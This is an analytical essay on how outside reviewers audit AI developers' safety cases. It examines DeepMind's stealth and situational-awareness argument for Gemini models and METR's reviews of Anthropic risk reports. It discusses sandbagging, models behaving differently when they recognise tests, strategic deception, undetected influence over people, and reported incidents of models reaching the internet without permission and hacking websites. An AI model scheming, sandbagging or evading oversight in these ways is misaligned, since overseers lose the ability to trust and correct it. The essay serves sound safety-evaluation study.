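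If the first situation is possible, Q2 is false, and showing that the model lacks awareness proves nothing. If the second is possible, Q1 is false, and showing that it lacks stealth proves nothing. What the developer has to show depends on what H requires:

| What H requires | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Both S and A | Not-S or not-A |
| S, with or without A | Not-S |
| A, with or without S | Not-A |
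| At least one of S and A | Not-S and not-A |
| Neither | Something else entirely |

DeepMind assumes the case in the first row. The reviewers want its argument to meet the standard in the fourth row, where the only minimal support set contains not-S, not-A and the premise that H requires at least one of the abilities, so all three are necessary. The fifth row is the worst for DeepMind, because a model could fail all sixteen tests and still cause harm.

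Changing "or" to "and" makes the case harder to establish. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer accepts the premise about what H requires and is 80% sure of not-S and 80% sure of not-A. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that at least one is right is 96%, and the probability that both are right is 64%. But both could be wrong for the same reason, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If they are always right or wrong together, both probabilities are 80%, so including the second branch neither raises the probability under "or" nor lowers it under "and".

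The two defeaters are less decisive than they look. By DeepMind's definition, a model that is given facts about its situation and uses them to pursue a goal has at least part of situational awareness. The first defeater may therefore be a better objection to Q4, because the tests mostly check whether a model can discover such facts for itself. In the second defeater, the model causes harm openly and with people's agreement. Scheming is covert by definition, so this isn't a counterexample to a claim about scheming. Scheming requires some stealth, but it is disputed whether it requires as much as the most skilled people have. The reviewers argue that it may require less, because the tools and instructions around a model can supply part of both the stealth and the situational awareness.

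They also prefer "and" for a reason that doesn't depend on these situations. Guidance for CAE, the notation they used, discourages "or" arguments because a case often needs both branches to provide enough confidence. This is sensible when the evidence for each branch is weak, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's logic is wrong.

### Accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph about the historical success of oversight. They called the claim an intuitive analogy and looked for counterexamples.

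The reviewers discuss two incidents at length. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. According to the reviewers, the important factors were that someone had access to an important system and that the ordinary controls failed. Neither company's staff needed exceptional stealth to cause the damage.

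The reviewers define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage meets the definition, since the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses for the UK alone. However, the headline of their source gives £2.3 billion as the upper end of the range.

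A more serious difficulty is that both events were accidents. Companies release a great many changes, and these were two of the few that went badly wrong. A schemer would have to find such a change, release it on purpose and hide the intent. The accidents show that ordinary controls sometimes fail, but not that a saboteur of ordinary skill could rely on their failing, so they are only weak evidence against Q1.

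They are much stronger evidence against the claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This claim does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broad claim therefore needs a fifth premise, Q5, that oversight prevents every kind of severe harm that does not involve scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is the kind of event that Q5 rules out.

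The reviewers mention a third case only briefly, although it is closer to scheming. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion, far above the reviewers' threshold, after a trader under normal oversight deliberately hid unauthorised positions from the bank. DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at concealment. The two sides would then have to say how good "top human-level" is, which the paper does not define precisely.

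The reviewers also checked the sources for Q2. DeepMind cites two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers read the first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, as supporting the view that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, though it does not specify how much. The second, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also covers failures that need none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it. DeepMind does not mention these failures. They are not scheming, so they count against the broad claim but not against Q2. The reviewers' stronger objection is that none of the works DeepMind cites shows that "basic" is the right threshold.

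Even if DeepMind gave up Q1, it could still argue from Q2 and Q4. The reviewers also describe how severe harm could happen without either ability, for example if an employee gives a model excessive permissions by mistake. They suggest that DeepMind could deal with such cases by adding "through scheming" to its main claim. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would then need separate arguments about accidents and misuse.

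### What the test results support

Two reviewers weighed the evidence for each claim about the tests as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but gave verbal grades instead of probabilities, which they considered too subjective. The five grades ranged from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
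| Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind needs a premise like P2, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and also has to show that its tests resemble real scheming. The reviewers think the results are reasonable evidence that the model does badly on these tasks. They are much less sure that the results apply to a deployed system with tools and memory, which could do more than the model did in the tests.

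The reviewers also think the tests provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file, and the other two each check something different. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. They consider only two of the five stealth tests good evidence for Q3. A third also depends heavily on planning. They treat the remaining two, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people, as weak evidence against Q3.

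DeepMind's stealth tests measure their target ability better than its awareness tests do, but the stealth route also relies on the doubtful comparison with employees. The awareness route avoids that comparison, but its tests are narrower.

The reviewers add that a model might fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools or gives up too soon. This matters less than they imply, because a model that knows about its situation but lacks the skill to exploit it still can't cause harm in that way. However, better software around the model could make up for the missing skill. Sandbagging is different because a model that fails on purpose might succeed when it matters.

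To sandbag, a model needs some awareness that it is being tested. If DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks this awareness, the argument would be circular in the same way as supporting P2 with I, because its evidence comes from tests that are reliable only if the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers make the same point. They also complain that DeepMind offers no proof that sandbagging did not happen. Nobody could prove that from test results alone, so a fairer request would be for evidence from methods designed to bring out hidden ability, which the reviewers say DeepMind did not use.

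### Three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases to try to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

**The tests cannot support the claim.** This counter-case attacks Q3 and Q4. It combines the objections about sandbagging and narrow tests with the general objection that testing a system from the outside cannot provide enough assurance when failure would be severe. The reviewers say that such systems typically need a failure probability of about 10<sup>-9</sup>, but do not say whether this is per hour, per year or per use. The figure comes from other safety-critical industries, and DeepMind never claimed to meet it. If the reviewers are right, no set of tests would be enough, and DeepMind would need a different kind of evidence.

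**Human oversight may not work as assumed.** DeepMind doesn't say who would check the model's work or who could shut it down. AI systems work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and reviewers may come to trust them too much. DeepMind's own tests found that models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. This counter-case is a serious objection to Q1 and the broad claim, but it does not affect Q2 or Q4.

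**Testing the product is not enough.** Other safety-critical industries also examine how a company works. The reviewers list four things that test results leave out:

- Control over changes to the model after testing.
- Protection of the testing software from the model itself.
- Managers with the authority to stop a deployment.
- Competent staff who can report problems without blame.

The first is the premise that the tested and deployed versions match. The second would affect both routes, since a model that could tamper with its results could make Q3 and Q4 look true. The last two are not premises of an argument that a model lacks an ability. A badly managed company might still have a harmless model, but it would be less likely to notice if the model became harmful.

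### What was missing

The reviewers had to supply several parts of the case themselves. They amount to different kinds of absent premise:

| Missing item | What DeepMind published | Kind of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of severe harm | Examples, such as cyberattacks, but no threshold | Never stated |
| Model of the system | Details of the tested models, but not of the deployed system's tools, memory or number of copies | Never stated |
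| Model of its setting | The phrase "internal deployment", without saying which teams would use the model or for what | Never stated |
| Justified period of validity | A limit of four months for immediate successors | Stated without evidence |
| Reason for accepting known defeaters | A judgement that the case would hold in the near future | Stated without evidence |
| List of hazards and targets for reducing risk | Three informal threat models | Never stated, or withheld |

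The definition affects whether Q1 and Q2 are true. Causing a billion-dollar outage may require no stealth, but taking over a company probably requires a lot. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide the exact threshold. The reviewers replied that, until society does, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its case covers.

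The lack of a system model has a similar effect on Q3 and Q4. The reviewers drew up their own system model with eleven components, including memory, safety monitors and a person who approves the work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. The setting was just as unclear, because "internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

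DeepMind gave its case a period of validity, but defined it by date rather than by any measurable change in the model. Meanwhile, it was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their circumstances, because those abilities make a model more useful. That work also tends to undermine Q3 and Q4, so a date alone is a poor guide to when the case expires.

DeepMind found and published the defeaters, but it did not estimate the risk that each one leaves or explain why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers could therefore only assume that DeepMind had accepted the doubts, and they concluded that the case was incomplete.

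They judged the paper by the standards of a case that supports a deployment decision. These standards seem right for a claim this strong, but they are demanding for a research paper, which may be what DeepMind intended. Readers wouldn't expect an exploratory paper to include a hazard log.

### Later uses of the argument

The dates suggest that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was not based on the published case. In April 2025 Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) criticised Google for not publishing the model's card, the document that normally reports safety testing. Phuong and colleagues published their paper the following month. But DeepMind may already have had the results in April, and the card Google published in June cites the paper. The reviewers found that neither the card nor the company's safety framework settled the question.

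In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used the argument again, repeating that severe harm through misalignment requires basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness.

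Google discounted a worrying result because of this argument. Yet the same report described the approach to misalignment as exploratory, with no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google had also run the tests on a similar earlier version, and relied on general capability tests to show that the final version was not materially different.

Google gave much less detail for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains in the machine learning research and misalignment tests but said that the model was too inconsistent to reach Google's thresholds. Inconsistency is less reassuring than inability, because one success may be enough.

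Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, made the two abilities part of the company's formal rules. A model reaches a "tracked capability level" when its stealth and situational awareness are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google deems the risk acceptable for a model below all of the framework's levels. If a model reaches this one, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, which it can accept if safeguards are adequate or if the model is very unlikely to be inclined to cause such harm.

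A model that lacks either ability still falls below the level, so the "or" that the reviewers criticised is now part of a rule for accepting risk. Google has also changed the harm that the level concerns. Phuong and colleagues wrote about severe harm, but the framework uses tracked levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", and reaching a tracked level does not trigger the requirement for a safety case. The framework's glossary defines internal deployment as use by Google employees, which would have answered one of the reviewers' questions, but it does not define severe harm.

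## How outside reviewers audit a developer's argument

When DeepMind's paper left out a piece of evidence, outside reviewers often couldn't tell whether the company had it. Reviewers can check more if the developer shows them unpublished material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models this way. How much such a review can establish depends partly on the records the developer kept.

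### What makes a chain auditable

A chain is auditable if someone who did not write it can trace each conclusion to its support and find out who vouched for that support, and when. Suppose M's developer keeps this record for P2:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | P2: if M could do the dangerous task, it would have succeeded in these tests |
| Used in | The step from P1, P2 and P3 to I |
| Evidence | Prompt report, version 3; fine-tuning log, runs 1 to 40 |
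| Owner | The head of testing |
| Last checked | 4 May, on the version of M now on the servers |
| Changes | 28 April: added the fine-tuning log after a colleague's objection |
| Withheld | Pages 6 to 8 of the prompt report, which describe working attacks |

The label confirms that the reviewer and the developer are discussing the same statement. The reviewer can question the owner, and the date shows whether the check came before or after the last update to M. If the developer weakened a premise after a bad result, the list of changes shows that a stronger version failed, which the final wording alone would not reveal. If the developer removes pages without marking the gap, readers will assume they have the whole report.

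A false premise can have a perfect record. Auditability only makes it possible for someone else to discover that the premise is false.

### Why someone outside should read it

Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes what can happen when everyone involved expects a safety case to succeed. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up the case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, before the fatal fire over Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many. The project's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

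Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers trying to show that a system is safe will find evidence of safety, but they would look elsewhere and read the same evidence differently if they were trying to show that it is unsafe. She thinks safety specialists should try to show that a system is unsafe, since everyone else on a project is already trying to show that it is safe.

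Defenders of safety cases largely accept the diagnosis but disagree about the remedy. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about danger. Bloomfield and Rushby require a documented search for defeaters, so writers must look for ways the system may be unsafe, as Leveson wants, as well as argue that it is safe. Replacing the safety case with another kind of document would not remove the developer's motive to win approval.

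DeepMind's case partly supports both sides. DeepMind raised many of the objections itself, but the objections to the "or" came from outside.

### Anthropic's argument about automated research

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. One section of the February 2026 *Risk Report* concerns a model that could do research and development without people. Such a model might speed up the development of weapons, or of AI itself, beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable public model at the time, and for its weaker models.

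METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in April 2026, sets out the argument. As a chain, it has four premises:

| Label | Premise | Anthropic's support |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and is not close to doing so | Mainly a survey of 16 staff |
| D2 | A model that cannot do this cannot fully automate AI research | Full automation would include entry-level work |
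| D3 | A model that cannot fully automate AI research cannot automate dangerous research in other fields | A statement that AI research is an "early proxy" for the others |
| D4 | Only full automation would bring the catastrophic risk | Never stated |

Anthropic did not publish a list like this, so METR had to choose which claims to assess. It notes that nothing in the original text marks those claims as special. Written out, the argument has only one minimal support set, which contains all four premises, so each premise is necessary. DeepMind's argument had two routes to its conclusion.

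### Sixteen answers

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show what the model was unable to do and relied on a survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The survey's lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 40% would both have chosen it, so that answer is not evidence for the lower figure over the higher one. Even sixteen such answers could not have supported the words "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

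Five participants first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

However, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that the summary "miscounts one missing response to a question as a negative response". The summary should have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

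This is the closed-world mistake on a small scale. The sixteenth person's answer was missing, and the summary counted that person as thinking the threshold was not met. Although the count changes only from sixteen to fifteen, the error matters because "none" is a claim about everyone, and the missing answer came from one of the people who had first indicated a higher risk. METR rated the miscount a significant issue and the survey's small size a minor one.

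The follow-up could also introduce a bias. If two people misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low, Anthropic would correct only the first two mistakes by contacting only those with high answers. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges.

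The survey's wording might also have influenced people's answers. It began by saying that the results were one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stricter safeguards. The table with the key question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called these minor issues.

More fundamentally, METR doubted whether people can judge at all what AI can do for them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical that staff could estimate the upper limit of a new model's abilities after using it only briefly.

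### The possibility the argument left out

METR's objection to D4 would stand even if the survey had been perfect. AI systems might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up progress enormously.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two for deciding what to try and eight for building, running and analysing experiments. If AI cuts the eight weeks to one day, the project takes a little over two weeks, and a team could finish nearly five projects in the time it used to need for one. These figures are invented, and a shortage of computers might slow the team down. But the example shows that D4 is not obvious, and Anthropic gave no argument for it.

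METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remained in control. The finding shows that AI can speed up research substantially before it automates the whole process, though a nearly doubled rate of progress is not catastrophic and the finding concerns stronger models than Opus 4.6.

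Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. The 1.9 figure measures the pace of progress, not individual productivity, so the two do not contradict each other. But the gap is a good reason not to base a safety argument on staff self-reports.

D3 was missing an argument as well. METR thought AI research is probably an early proxy for other fields, but said that Anthropic should support this by comparing how models perform in each. METR did not investigate it closely because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

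### A true claim with a broken chain

METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from its own agreement with the claim:

| Claim | Reasoning | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

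The second claim is that the first leads to the third. METR accepted the first and third claims but not the second. It agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion.

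METR had in effect found a second support set for the same conclusion, which Anthropic had not offered. This set has its own hidden premise, that someone would have noticed and reported such automation. The premise seems reasonable for a model with many users, but less so for a company that automates its own research and has reasons to keep quiet.

How a company argues matters even when its conclusion is right. The months of public use came after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have supported the decision to release it. METR's evidence is also about Opus 4.6 alone. If Anthropic had repeated its survey for a much stronger model, employees might again have ticked "<50%", and the same argument would have led to the same conclusion whether or not it was still true. Readers would have no warning, because a sound argument and one that is right by luck lead to the same stated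 conclusion.

METR's rating scale can make a failed argument harder to spot. METR rates an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change the report's key conclusion, so an argument that fails completely can have no critical issues if its conclusion is true. In its summary, METR says plainly that the evidence is inadequate and adds that it might have rated some issues critical without the outside evidence. Someone who looked only at the ratings could still think the argument was fairly sound.

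### Asking the developer to confirm the premises

METR had tried a more direct way of finding hidden premises the year before. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote the report, described it as practice for obligations the company might face later.

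METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain briefly. The assumptions included:

- No training had silently reduced the abilities that the tests were meant to measure.
- Nobody at Anthropic had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.
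- Anthropic had not trained the model's written reasoning to look innocent.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic itself had seen.

Each of these could be a hidden premise in almost any argument from test results. The checklist turns an unstated premise into a statement the company is responsible for. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. It was able to conduct only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. Anthropic's answers are not public.

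Anthropic changed one answer after METR asked for details. It had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, but further investigation found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This was relevant to one of the report's three main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR ended up only mostly agreeing with that claim, although it still agreed that the overall risk was low.

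### Judging what the public cannot see

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the pilot report and asked METR to comment on the removals. METR considered their scope, the stated reasons for them, whether they reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small, marked where they occurred, and justified by the risk of misuse or by commercial sensitivity. The last of the four questions helps a public reader most. METR said the only redacted material that affected its assessment was an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

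METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the next report in the series, on Opus 4.6. METR again had the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and discussed the redactions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several subclaims were weak. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaves as intended, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. As with the research section, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

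The February section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey whose questions the public could not read. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left this material out. A report with no redactions can therefore still be impossible for an ordinary reader to audit.

### What Anthropic changed

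In 2025 Anthropic revised its pilot report several times while METR reviewed it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the drop in the totals. It rewrote the parts affected by the finding about training pressure. On METR's recommendation, it also told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but it did not tell them the estimate.

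METR wrote two reviews of the February research section, one of the text as it stood and one that allowed for expected corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. Both corrections concern how Anthropic reported its evidence. The problems with D1, D3 and D4 appear in both reviews.

By August Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". A threshold of that kind no longer depends on D4. It is unclear whether METR's criticism prompted the change.

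### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation on 15 July and was published a month later. It lists the policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds and redaction rules, as the change log of an auditable chain should. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts in ways its developers would object to) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

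The section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, with numbered subclaims beneath them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how they fit together. Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each, it multiplies the probability that this kind exists, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

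| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very low (Claim 3) | Not mentioned | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The second row depends mostly on Claim 3, because one of its factors has no estimate and another is only "somewhat low". Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine Anthropic's oversight without detection, does not appear in the table, but several of the other claims rely on it. Much of the reasoning elsewhere is that Anthropic has seen no sign of a problem and would have seen one if it existed. Claim 1 supports the idea that Anthropic would have seen a problem, as P2 does for M's tests. According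 to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The numbering let people with no special access criticise particular claims. thezvi disputes Claim 7, that Anthropic's list of eight ways a catastrophe could happen is sufficient. This is a completeness premise like P5. He argues that when a company lists dangers and explains how it has dealt with each one, the explanations reveal little about dangers that are not on the list. He also offers a defeater for the premise that Anthropic would notice a problem. During evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

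Anthropic included a review of the section by its own model, Claude. The review cannot count as independent support for Claim 1, because anyone who doubts whether Anthropic's models are open with their overseers has the same reason to doubt a review that one of them wrote. A model may well still spot a weak argument, and according to thezvi, Claude shared one of his concerns.

The report came without an outside review, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, could have requested but had not. METR has since reviewed two of the three main sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section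 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its review of the February report, METR had judged the conclusion true but inadequately supported. This time it also doubted one of the company's findings.

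Neither review covers the third section, on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats that section as the most serious part of the report. The section describes Anthropic's failure to run its filters for bioweapons requests on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Access, independence and time

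METR has worked on different terms each time:

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Checked it before publication; changed nothing |
| February research section, April 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal documents | Could redact or veto; did neither |
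| Opus 5.5 before release, September 2026 | The model itself, through an API for ten business days | Could edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| August misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Could redact unpublished information, and did |

Even with the best access, METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for some things. In 2025 it could not directly verify the company's estimates of computing power. When it reviewed the February research section, it saw summaries of the conversations with the five employees but not the conversations themselves.

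More access can also mean that less of the evidence reaches the public. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. To accept those conclusions, readers have to trust METR's judgment of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

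A developer's power to block reviews can mislead readers. The published reviews may be a favourable selection, and even if the developer never blocks one, reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a block. In the February case, Anthropic reduced the selection problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants to limit developers' control to redactions in future. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms after a later announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators.

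Payment can also affect a reviewer's independence. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removed one motive to please the developer. But it still needed Anthropic's permission to see anything, and a reviewer that wants future access has some reason to soften its criticism.

Time may be the hardest limit. METR reviewed the February research section for more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, while the public was already using Opus 4.6. Its review of the August research section came out sixteen weeks after the date the section describes. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. The August review was deeper than earlier ones, but it covered models that were no longer Anthropic's newest.

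An evaluation before release can inform the deployment decision, but reviewers have less time for it. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks and published its summary on the day Anthropic launched the model. METR assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policy.

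## What a missing premise should mean for the decision

A reviewer can leave C marked "unknown", but the developer still has to decide whether customers get M. Suppose that P1, P3 and P5 hold, and that nobody has settled P2 (the tests drew out M's full ability) or P4 (safeguards block the task). Establishing either one would complete the case. Until then C is unproven, though M may still be harmless. The chain alone doesn't determine what the developer should do in the meantime, because that depends on whether it would be worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one.

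Wrongly releasing M is a more visible mistake than wrongly holding it back. If M helps someone cause severe harm, there will be an inquiry, but if the developer holds it back, the customers who would have benefited may never hear of it. This gives regulators, who get the blame for disasters, some reason to refuse too often. Developers have some reason to refuse too rarely, because they earn money from releases.

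| Rule | What happens to M |
|---|---|
| Refuse until the case is complete | M stays off the API until the developer establishes P2 or P4 |
| Permit with conditions or for a limited use | Twenty vetted customers get M, and staff read all their requests |
| Permit and record the doubt | M goes on the API, and a named manager signs for the gap |
| Weigh the gap against the benefits | M goes on the API if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm |

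### Refuse until the case is complete

The developer knows M best, gains from the release and can run the missing test more cheaply than anyone else, so it seems fair to delay M until the developer has run it. Delay is also easier to reverse than harm, since a delayed model can still be released but a cyberattack can't be undone. A firm rule gives the developer a reason to run the test early, which it wouldn't have if it expected reviewers to overlook the gap.

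Taken literally, though, the rule would keep almost every model off the market, because P5 depends on a search for other routes to severe harm and no such search is ever complete. A developer facing this impossible requirement is likely to declare P5 established after a short search. Some evidence also comes only from use. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because months of public use had produced no sign of the problem, and a strict rule would have prevented that use.

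Refusing to deploy M can also do harm. Suppose customers want M to find security holes in their own software. While the developer completes its case, attackers can keep exploiting the holes that M would have found.

### Permit less than the developer asked for

A developer that can't establish C may be able to establish a narrower claim. For example, it could offer M to twenty vetted customers for a month while staff read every request. P4 then becomes "staff would notice and stop any attempt at the dangerous task", which the developer might be able to test in a week. The new claim still depends on P5, but no longer on safeguards that work without people watching. The month of use may also provide evidence for the original claim.

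But each condition becomes a premise, which can be missing like any other. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a fictional robot maker called RobotCorp restricts its safety and cybersecurity teams' use of an AI coding agent. The paper lists among its open defeaters the possibility that someone breaks the restriction and nobody notices. It suggests that monitoring might deal with this, but then the case depends on the monitoring.

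A limit on the number of customers also gives little protection if a single customer could cause severe harm. The limit may not last either, since twenty customers can become two thousand over a few months without anyone deciding that the evidence supports the larger number.

### Permit and record the doubt

Every real safety case contains some doubt, and the defence industry has a procedure for accepting it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk Acceptance* (2022) defines risk acceptance as a "systematic process by which relevant stakeholders agree that risk may be accepted". Managers at the appropriate level must review every risk before the person with formal responsibility for safety authorises the safety case report. The ministry's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires the contractor, the project's safety manager and a safety panel to agree at least that the risk meets set criteria and is as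 low as reasonably practicable. They should settle the acceptance process early in the project.

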